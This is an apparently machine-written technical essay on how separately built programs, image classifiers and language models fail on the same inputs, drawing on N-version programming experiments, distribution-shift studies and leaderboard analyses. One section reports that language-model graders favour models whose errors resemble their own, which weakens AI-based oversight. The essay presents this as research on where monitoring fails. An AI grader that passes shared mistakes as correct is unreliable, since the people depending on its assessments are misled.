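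Eckhardt and Lee assume that the mix of inputs stays constant, but a break in conditions can change it. Suppose q, the probability that a randomly chosen model fails on a given input, is 0.8 on hard inputs and 0.02 on the rest, and the share of hard inputs rises. The correlation between two models' failures is the variance of q divided by (mean of q) × (1 − mean of q). For equally accurate classifiers, this correlation equals the chance-adjusted error overlap.

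| Share of hard inputs | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Correlation | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | 3.2% | 0.52 | 4.6% |
| 40% | 33.2% | 25.6% | 0.66 | 35.9% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 64.0% | 0 | 89.6% |

When the hard share rises from 5% to 40%, joint failures become eight times as common, the correlation increases, and voting goes from slightly helpful to slightly harmful. On an input that most versions get wrong, a vote is more likely to be wrong than a single version is, and with very many versions it fails on every such input. Adding versions can therefore make a vote fail more often. With 5% hard inputs, the failure rate is 4.6% with three versions and rises towards 5% with more.

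### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

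Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

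Some of the errors came from the same gap in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 tests, including all 37 that another of them failed. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities.

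The experiment's results contradict the assumption that the programs fail independently, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, but they do not show why particular inputs were hard. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, or that testing catches individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. They doubt that the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed flaws in it. They also caution that the result comes from a single application and does not mean that voting is useless.

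Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Forty-eight programs, written by five coding systems in three programming languages, passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

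Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the worst program's isolated failures, but it could not correct a fault that two of the three programs shared. Nearly a third of all possible groups failed at least once.

Neither experiment included a change in conditions, because every test came from the same random generator. But in both, the joint failure rate depended on how often the generator produced the difficult cases, so joint failures would become more common if those cases did.

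### When the correlation falls

A break can also make errors less correlated. In the formula, this happens when own variance grows by a larger factor than shared variance. If shared variance doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 while own variance quadruples from 1 to 4, the correlation drops from 0.20 to 0.11. Averaging ten models then removes 80% of a single model's error, up from 72%, but the error of the average still rises from 0.35 to 0.9.

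New inputs outside the old range are a likely cause. *Pre-Training Estimators for Structural Models* (2025) notes that a tree-based model and a neural network trained on the same examples should give similar predictions in the region those examples cover, but tend to extrapolate very differently. It proposes treating a large difference between the two predictions as a warning that the input is unlike the training data. Such a warning can miss errors that models share, as in the x² example, where the tree and the nearest-neighbour method agree almost perfectly at x = 2.5 and both are wrong by more than 5.

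A model's own error can also offset the shared error, although the derivation assumed the two were unrelated. In the 2009 flu pandemic, for instance, a model that used only searches for "symptoms of flu" would have avoided much of the error of Google's model, which also relied on searches about complications. Applying different methods to the same inputs gives no such protection when one of those inputs stops being predictive.

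For classifiers, the correlation can also fall because every input has become hard, as in the last row of the table of hard inputs. There, q no longer varies, so the correlation is zero, but two versions now fail together on 64% of inputs, which is the classifier's equivalent of a constant bias in forecasts.

### Correlations among standard models

Measurements on ordinary data give some idea of how much error models share before conditions change. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, trained several common types of model to predict house prices in Californian districts: linear regression, a generalized additive model, two small neural networks, and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost.

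Every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The errors of the two tree methods and the additive model were strongly correlated with one another (above 0.7). Those of the two neural networks were also closely correlated with each other and with those of linear regression. An additive model and a random forest work quite differently, so using different methods did not guarantee a low correlation.

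Li and colleagues trained eight XGBoost models on the same data, leaving one input out of each, but the models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. The correlation was strongest among the four models that lacked housing age, number of rooms, population or number of households. All four still had location and income, the most useful predictors, so a change in the relation between location and price could affect all four.

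Error correlations varied more among image classifiers. On small photographs of common objects, random forest and XGBoost again had closely correlated errors, as did two convolutional networks, but the convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other types. These correlations were measured with φ_K, a coefficient that also works for right-or-wrong data, so they are not directly comparable with the house-price figures. Correlations were more widespread among text classifiers built on different large language models, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' similar architecture.

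They also looked at models built on the same pretrained network but adapted to different image datasets. Some pretrained networks led to fewer errors than others whatever the dataset. The adapted models' average error rates were therefore correlated, but this does not show that the models fail on the same cases, since each was tested on its own images.

These models were all trained on small or medium-sized datasets, and Li and colleagues did not try to maximise their accuracy. Models for the same task also shared training data, which tends to raise the correlations between their errors. The house-price correlations include error from price variation that the recorded inputs cannot predict, which no choice of model would remove. The test districts were a random fifth of the data, so the figures apply to a single regime. A break that raised prices in some districts and lowered them in others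 would add to the shared error variance, and the correlations would rise unless the models' own errors grew even faster.

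## Shared errors among image classifiers tested on shifted data

Image classification offers controlled evidence on shared failure, because researchers can test hundreds of separately built models on the same shifted images and check every answer. The work began with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. For years researchers had compared models on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images and kept the designs that scored well. When researchers gathered new test images, the models that scored higher on the old ones also scored higher on the new ones. This was puzzling, because years of selection on the same images should have favoured models that suited those images and did worse on others.

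### Overlap on ordinary test images

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggested that the models were too similar for this kind of selection to do much harm. If two models misclassify almost the same images, a lucky choice of test images helps both equally, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading score.

In a comparison of 66 ImageNet models across all 2,145 possible pairs, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors were independent, the figure would have been 62%. The chance-adjusted error overlap is about 0.6.

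The whole group was even further from independence. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. Their average accuracy was 75.6%, and 66 independent models with that accuracy would all be right on only about one image in 100 million.

Highly accurate models overlapped to a similar degree. Mania and colleagues randomly selected 20 networks from an automated search for good designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and pairs were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images. They would match on 93.8% by chance, so the adjusted overlap is again about 0.6.

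### Why similar models fall on a line

Researchers built ImageNet-V2 by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy still fell by 11% to 14%. On a plot of each model's new accuracy against its old accuracy, the points lay almost on a straight line.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explained the line by the similarity of the models. They defined the dominance probability of a pair as the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, with p₂ the higher, and D is the dominance probability, then

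share right or wrong together = 1 − (p₂ − p₁) − 2D

For a given gap in accuracy, a lower D means more overlap. Among the 66 ImageNet models, D was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs. By comparison, two independent models with accuracies of 60% and 70% would have a D of 0.18.

The argument is about three models at a time. Suppose their accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, and D is zero for every pair, so each model correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does. The images then fall into four groups, and a shift changes the size of each group.

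| Images | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 60% | 50% |
| Only the weakest wrong | 10% | 12% |
| Only the strongest right | 10% | 8% |
| All three wrong | 20% | 30% |

On the new data the accuracies are 50%, 62% and 70%. A straight line through the weakest and strongest models would put the middle one at 60%, 2 points below its actual accuracy. The first group cannot cause this deviation, because it moves all three models equally. Only an unequal change in the two middle groups can. If neither of them can grow or shrink by more than a fifth, the deviation can be at most 2 points.

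Neither low dominance nor a limited shift is enough on its own to keep models near the line. With low dominance but no limit on the shift, the two middle groups could become 40% and 0%, with 50% in the first. The accuracies would then be 50%, 90% and 90%, putting the middle model 20 points off the line. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, groups of this kind shrank by at most 31% and grew by at most 38%, give or take less than a percentage point. Mania and Sra show that without low dominance, a shift of that size could leave three independent models with the same starting accuracies at 65%, 57% and 83%. The middle model would be 16 points off the line, compared with a maximum of 5.5 points if D were zero.

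The two conditions together guarantee something close to a line, but a line could also arise without them. Mania and Sra did not explain why the models are so similar.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds across more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour methods, random forests, convolutional networks and transformers. For each shift, they trained a set of models on the old data, measured accuracy on held-out old data and on the new data, and fitted a line relating the two accuracies.

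Before fitting the line, they applied a probit transformation (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve) to both accuracies. It stretches the ends of the scale, so a step from 98% to 99% is larger than one from 50% to 51%. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for.

| Old data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
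| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, matching categories from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–13 | The same regions, 2016–18 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

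The satellite images are the closest of these to a change of regime, because the new images come from later years. A model's score on them is its accuracy in the region where it is least accurate.

Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data only moved it along the line. On CIFAR-10, the older methods lay on the same line as the neural networks. For these shifts, then, switching to another kind of model with the same accuracy on the old data did not improve accuracy on the new data.

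### What the line leaves open

A line relates average accuracies, and models can have the same average without failing on the same images. Suppose two models both fall from 90% to 80% accuracy, so each gets 20 out of 100 new images wrong. They could get the same 20 wrong, or 20 different ones each, and the plot would look the same.

A theorem by Miller and colleagues shows that classifiers can lie on the line even if their errors are almost independent. They consider two equally common classes whose inputs form round clouds around two centres. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, and adds a push in a random direction. If the inputs have many dimensions, the shift multiplies the probit-transformed accuracy of any linear classifier built without knowledge of that direction by roughly α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a 90% accurate classifier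 falls to about 82%. The theorem does not require the classifiers to resemble one another.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured agreement, the share of images to which two models give the same label, for hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts. For each shift, plotting agreement on new data against agreement on old data gave a second line close to the accuracy line.

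| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Simulated fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

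Where the accuracy line fitted well, its slope was statistically indistinguishable from that of the agreement line on every shift in the main analysis except CIFAR-10.2. This match held only for neural networks. Pairs of random forests or nearest-neighbour models often had a straight agreement line too, but it differed from their accuracy line.

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the agreement line on unlabelled new images and use it to estimate accuracy. The better of two versions of this method missed the true accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points on satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, but by about 5 on the wildlife-camera images and the tissue slides.

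Agreement also limits how independent the errors can be. Two models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so a low rate of disagreement leaves little room for separate errors. If both have accuracy p and they agree on a share A of images, then

share both wrong ≥ (1 − p) − (1 − A)/2

If two networks are each 75% accurate on ImageNet and agree on 75% of its images, the fitted lines put their accuracy on ImageNet-V2 at about 63% and their agreement at about 65%. Independent networks of that accuracy would agree on only about 40% of the images. By the formula, both networks are wrong on at least 19.5% of the images, compared with 13.8% under independence, so their errors still overlap more than chance would produce after the shift.

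A more direct test is to count failures image by image. Geirhos and colleagues did this with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and tested on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chance-adjusted overlap between networks averaged 0.62 for the line drawings, 0.48 for the silhouettes and 0.67 for the combined pictures. The closest pair scored 0.79, although one network had 121 layers and the other had 18 and a different design. Individual scores are uncertain because there were only 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes, but the averages are far above zero. The networks failed on the same shifted images, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that combining them may help less than one would hope.

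### Hard images or shared features

The errors may overlap because some images are hard for any classifier, just as some inputs are hard for any program in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. Networks trained on the same data may also learn the same features, and so fail together on images where those features are missing or misleading.

Meding and colleagues argue that classifiers share errors because some images are hard. They started with an 18-layer network and changed its architecture, training method, data order or random starting values, one at a time. The adjusted overlap with the original network's errors stayed at about 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture made barely more difference than small random variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

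Meding and colleagues then took eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including a transformer, a recurrent network and a model trained on images with captions. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of ImageNet's test images, which Meding and colleagues call trivial. At least ten were wrong on another 11.5%, which they call impossible. Some of the impossible images were mislabeled, but most were not.

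Removing the trivial and impossible images reduced the adjusted overlap between models, in many cases to nearly zero. This suggests that the mix of very easy and very hard images had hidden real differences between the models.

That conclusion is too strong, because removing images on which the models agree is bound to lower the overlap. With only two models, it would leave nothing but disagreements. The effect is weaker with eleven models but still large. If every number of failures per image from 0 to 11 is equally common, the adjusted overlap between two models is 0.33. Removing the images on which at least ten models had the same result lowers it to 0.09, although the models are the same. Meding and colleagues reply, correctly, that two models could still agree on the remaining images, but the fall towards zero does not show how much of the original overlap came from the images.

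Their experiments with people are more informative. People with no training in machine learning saw one trivial and one impossible image, and 81% of the time they picked the one that was easier for networks. Impossible images often contained several kinds of object or showed an object in an unusual way. Average accuracy was 0.61 on images that observers called normal and 0.34 on those they called very odd.

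Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) provide the evidence for shared features in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 networks of the same design on random subsets of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then extracted the 50 main patterns of activity across the test images from each network's last layer before the output. They counted two networks' patterns as the same feature if the patterns were strongly correlated.

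A few features were very common in the images, and many were rare. Features that appeared in more images had been learned by more networks. Pairs of networks with many features in common reliably shared many of their mistakes, but pairs with few in common varied widely in how many they shared. The relation also appeared among more than 20 networks of different designs. Some of this relation is to be expected, because a network computes its answer directly from the layer in which Jiang and colleagues looked for features. Two networks with similar activity in that layer will tend to give similar answers, right or wrong.

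The two explanations can both be true. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the images that networks classified with low confidence tended to contain the rarer features. An image may therefore be hard to classify because the training data contained few others like it.

Comparisons with people support this view. Geirhos and colleagues found that the adjusted overlap between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on the pictures with conflicting textures. The networks also overlapped more with one another than people did with one another. If these images were hard in themselves, people and networks should have failed on more of the same ones.

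Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 images, without training them on CIFAR-10. When accuracy on the new test set is plotted against accuracy on the old one, these networks fall on a different line from networks trained on CIFAR-10, closer to equal accuracy on both sets. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from fitting the original training data. But the ImageNet networks were still somewhat less accurate on the new images, although people classify both sets about equally well. This suggests that part of the drop also comes from the new images being harder for current methods.

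Networks trained first on ImageNet and then on satellite images were more accurate on both old and new images, but they stayed on the same line as the other models. On the wildlife photographs, the same procedure produced a different line. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, conjectured that the lines reflect the datasets themselves and that new algorithms alone are unlikely to prevent the drops in accuracy. This conjecture fits the evidence on training data, though few of the experiments varied the data as thoroughly as the models.

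### Shifts that weaken or reverse the line

Models with the same score on old data sometimes do very differently on new data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in images of breast cancer tissue and tested them on slides from another hospital, which differed mainly in staining and imaging. Among models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Models with such different accuracies cannot all be failing on the same images. A group of them would include some that still worked, but accuracy on the old data would not show which.

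Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear fit, to an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. This agrees with the theory of round clouds, in which the line depends on the shift preserving the clouds' shape.

The line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data can even slope downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong training labels with a misleading clue. In one experiment, they used satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 networks in all. The slope was negative among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones. It was positive with clean labels, despite the misleading clue, and positive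 but weaker among networks that stopped short of memorising the noisy labels.

A network can memorise a wrong label only by giving weight to details unrelated to the right answer. These details do little harm on familiar data, but a shift that changes many of them at once can push the network towards a wrong answer. In a simple linear version of the problem, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. The drop occurred because, at a fixed rate of wrong labels, more data also meant more wrong labels to memorise.

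Sanyal and colleagues created these conditions on purpose, so their results do not show how common a reversal is. But the results undermine the advice, which the earlier studies seemed to support, to choose the model with the best score on the old data.

Estimating accuracy from agreement has also proved less general. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. They scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses the order. The agreement method scored 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.859 on the satellite images. On the tissue slides it scored −0.637, so it tended to rank the worse models higher.

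The agreement method also did badly where the training data contained a strong spurious correlation. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, most of the blond people in the training data are women. Yu and colleagues tested the models on blond men, whom ordinary networks tend to classify as not blond with high confidence. The method scored 0.162 on these photographs, −0.530 on a group of chest X-rays, and 0.473 on photographs of waterbirds against a background of land. The other methods did little better, with at most one of the ten scoring above 0.7 on each dataset.

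A likely reason is that agreement alone doesn't reveal whether models are right or wrong together. All three tasks have two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Two independent models that are each 20% accurate agree on 68% of images, the same rate as two that are each 80% accurate. If every model relies on the same misleading clue, agreement can rise as accuracy falls.

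To check the role of spurious correlation, Yu and colleagues tested models on one category at a time in a dataset without a strong spurious correlation. The agreement method worked again, with scores from 0.68 to 0.92. But that dataset has seven categories, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree, and the comparison does not separate the effect of spurious correlation from the effect of the number of possible answers. Having only two possible answers does not alone make the method fail, since it scored 0.818 on a task of deciding whether online comments were toxic.

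## Shared errors among language models

Much of the evidence on shared errors among language models comes from multiple-choice questions. Because each question has several wrong answers, researchers can check whether two models make the same mistake, which is a stricter test of shared failure than checking whether both are wrong. A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text (pretraining). Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer (post-training). Developers train their models separately, but much of the text they use comes from the same public internet.

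### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. They compared every pair of models using published answers from two leaderboards, each of which ranks models on a common set of questions. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face has 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford University's HELM has 14,042 questions with four options each.

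| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

A regression then tested which pairs of models agreed most on their wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. Agreement fell by 2.2 points for each standard deviation increase in the size gap between two models. After allowing for these factors, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more than two models of average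 accuracy.

On HELM, the same difference in accuracy raised agreement by about 14 points, while having the same developer raised it by 2.2. The HELM regression left out architecture and size, which many developers do not disclose. The recorded features explained 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 61% on HELM.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because wrong options are seldom equally plausible. Suppose a model that gets a four-option question wrong picks the most plausible wrong option 75% of the time and the other two 15% and 10% of the time. Two such models, choosing independently, would give the same wrong answer in 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%, of cases, which matches the HELM figure. Differences in plausibility could also explain the effect of accuracy, since a better model may rule out the obviously wrong options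 and err only on the plausible ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for these differences or for how difficult each question is.

In some subjects, shared errors seem to come largely from tempting wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer.

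Shared errors among language models can affect the people they evaluate. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor candidates.

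### Overlap measured from probabilities

The chance-adjusted error overlap used for image classifiers counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers. It also ignores how confident they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed both features. Their measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities:

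observed = average over questions of the sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

Let P₁ and P₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and k the number of options per question. If the models were independent and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options, agreement would be

expected = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) / (k − 1)

As before, the adjusted overlap is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). For two models that each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.70, the adjusted overlap is 0.38.

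Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Overlap rose strongly with accuracy on two broad sets of questions, and the trend also appeared within individual subjects.

Some of the rise could come from more capable models being more confident, meaning that they put more of their probability on one option. Two identical models that gave a probability of 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each of the other three on every question would have an observed agreement of 0.52. The formula gives the same value for independent models, so the identical models' overlap would be zero. If they instead put all their probability on one option each time, and were right on 70% of questions, their overlap would be 1. Confidence is unlikely to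 be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures of similarity.

The trend matters because developers now often use one language model to grade another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues tested nine graders on the answers of 39 models and found that, even after controlling for accuracy, every grader gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own. For example, a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, gave a small Qwen model a score of 71% and a Llama model from Meta 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

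### Forecasts of the same event

Forecasting questions avoid the problem of tempting options but bring a different one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different developers, for the probability of each of 568 events. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and had all resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

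That conclusion does not follow from the correlation. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error therefore contains the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If the forecasts are independent of one another and of the outcome, the shared variance in the earlier formula for error correlation is the outcome's variance, and the own variance is the forecasts' variance.

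If half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is 0.04. The correlation is then 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. This is higher than Spiro's figure, even though the forecasters share no bias.

Forecasts like these would be useless, but allowing for some skill leads to much the same result. Suppose each model's forecasts are higher by s, on average, for events that happen than for events that do not, and otherwise vary independently with variance w. Writing V for the variance of the outcome,

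error correlation = (1 − s)²V / ((1 − s)²V + w)

With s = 0.25, V = 0.25 and w = 0.04, the correlation is 0.78. If the forecasts are right on average, their mean squared error, known as the Brier score, is 0.18. Spiro's models had Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18. So three models with nothing in common except the events they were forecasting could have produced roughly the correlation and accuracy that Spiro found.

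Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between human forecasters. The comparison would be informative only if the human errors were measured on the same kind of question, using the same definition of error. Kim and colleagues' analysis of résumé ratings has a similar weakness, because they subtract the same human rating from both models' scores before correlating them.

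Spiro's results contain better evidence of a shared bias. All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.14. With 568 questions, chance variation in the outcomes would typically move such an average by only about 0.02. The correlation does not reflect this shared tendency towards "yes" because it subtracts each model's average error.

There are several ways to look for further shared bias:

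- Correlate the forecasts separately among events that happened and events that did not. Within each group the outcome is constant, so it cannot produce a correlation. In the example above, the result would be zero. A positive result could still reflect shared knowledge, since two well-informed forecasters will rate the same events as likely.
- Subtract a good estimate of each event's probability in place of the outcome. The Metaculus community's forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.084, are a candidate. Mistakes in that estimate would again enter both models' errors, so it would be better to use a separate group of human forecasters for each model.
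- Check whether the models' common miss on one set of questions about a subject predicts their miss on new questions about it. Luck in the outcomes would not repeat.

Estimates of fixed quantities are easier to interpret because chance doesn't affect the true answer. The 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, so their errors correlated partly because they all depended on the true value. After they removed the linear part of this trend, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was still 0.60 to 0.69. This supports the claim that separately built models miss the same questions in the same direction much more strongly than Spiro's correlation does.

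### Hard questions or shared error

Even so, models may miss the same question because it is hard or misleading for anyone, as some images were for every classifier. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that such questions account for most of the overlap. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, Zinner found a median overlap of 0.498 on Goel and colleagues' measure. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between models was −0.018.

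The adjustment uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It takes a model's ability, a question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and predicts the probability that the model answers correctly. The analyst subtracts this probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlates the differences.

However, the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' answers. If nearly all the models fail on a question because they learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, the method counts the question as hard. In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failure, it estimates q, the share of possible models that fail on each input, and then removes the effect of variation in q. But that variation is the only reason joint failures exceed the rate expected from independent models, so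 the adjustment removes the excess from the measurement while the models still fail together just as often.

For the average pair, a result near zero is close to guaranteed. The simplest adjustment subtracts the models' average result on each question, so that the remainders for that question add up to zero. It follows that if M models have remainders of equal variance,

average correlation over all pairs = −1 / (M − 1)

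With 395 models, this is −0.003, however much the models have in common. With ten copies of one model, every remainder is zero and there is nothing left to correlate. A standard item response fit also makes the remainders add up to zero if every model answers every question. Zinner's figure may not match the formula exactly, because it is a median and covers only the 4% of pairs with enough questions in common. But the method should give a median close to zero whether or not the models share errors of their own.

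*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines the same problem more generally and partly revises the message of the leaderboard study, which Garg co-wrote. Jo and colleagues reanalysed HELM and the Hugging Face leaderboard with and without a difficulty term. Adding the term greatly reduced the correlations between models, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

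A sufficiently flexible adjustment can explain away any correlation between models' results. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question features makes the models look independent. One such feature is the list of models that get the question right. Once that list is known, every result is fixed and no correlation remains. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance, on grounds other than fit, which kinds of agreement count as ordinary.

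The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests' errors seemed almost unrelated. When they added other types of model, along with 25 artificial ones whose successes were independent, the forests' errors appeared correlated. Similarly, the errors of OpenAI's models on HELM seemed unrelated until the sample included other developers' models. Sampling only very similar models can therefore make their errors look less correlated than they are.

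Differences between pairs of models are more informative than the average, because every pair faces the same questions. Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Neither overall accuracy nor skill in particular subjects explained the clusters, which more closely matched the models' origins, such as a common contributor or model family. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture is present. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to work.

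Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also compared pairs of models. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better each pair's answers could be compressed together than separately. After correcting for length and character frequency, this measure picks up similarities in how the text is put together. They then tested the same models on ten unrelated sets of questions with definite answers. To account for wrong options that many models choose, they used the other 36 models to estimate each pair's chance of giving matching wrong answers on each question.

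Pairs of models with less similar writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was modest, at −0.22. Still, some of the overlap must come from the models, because questions that are equally hard for every model cannot explain why models with similar writing share more errors.

Zinner's newer data are also consistent with this. Ten models answered the same 1,500 new questions. After the difficulty adjustment, a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) remained between models from different families.

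When several models fail together, the harm to someone who relies on them is the same whatever the cause, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause. A model with different training could catch an error that comes from shared training data, but not one that comes from a question nobody could answer with the information given.

### Training data, post-training and model families

Spiro suggests three reasons why models from different developers might share errors, but did not test any of them: overlapping training text, similar post-training, and similar architecture. Across five subject areas, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT appeared. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training text. But the correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only five subject areas, and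 the outcomes are again used to calculate both the models' errors and the forecasters' errors.

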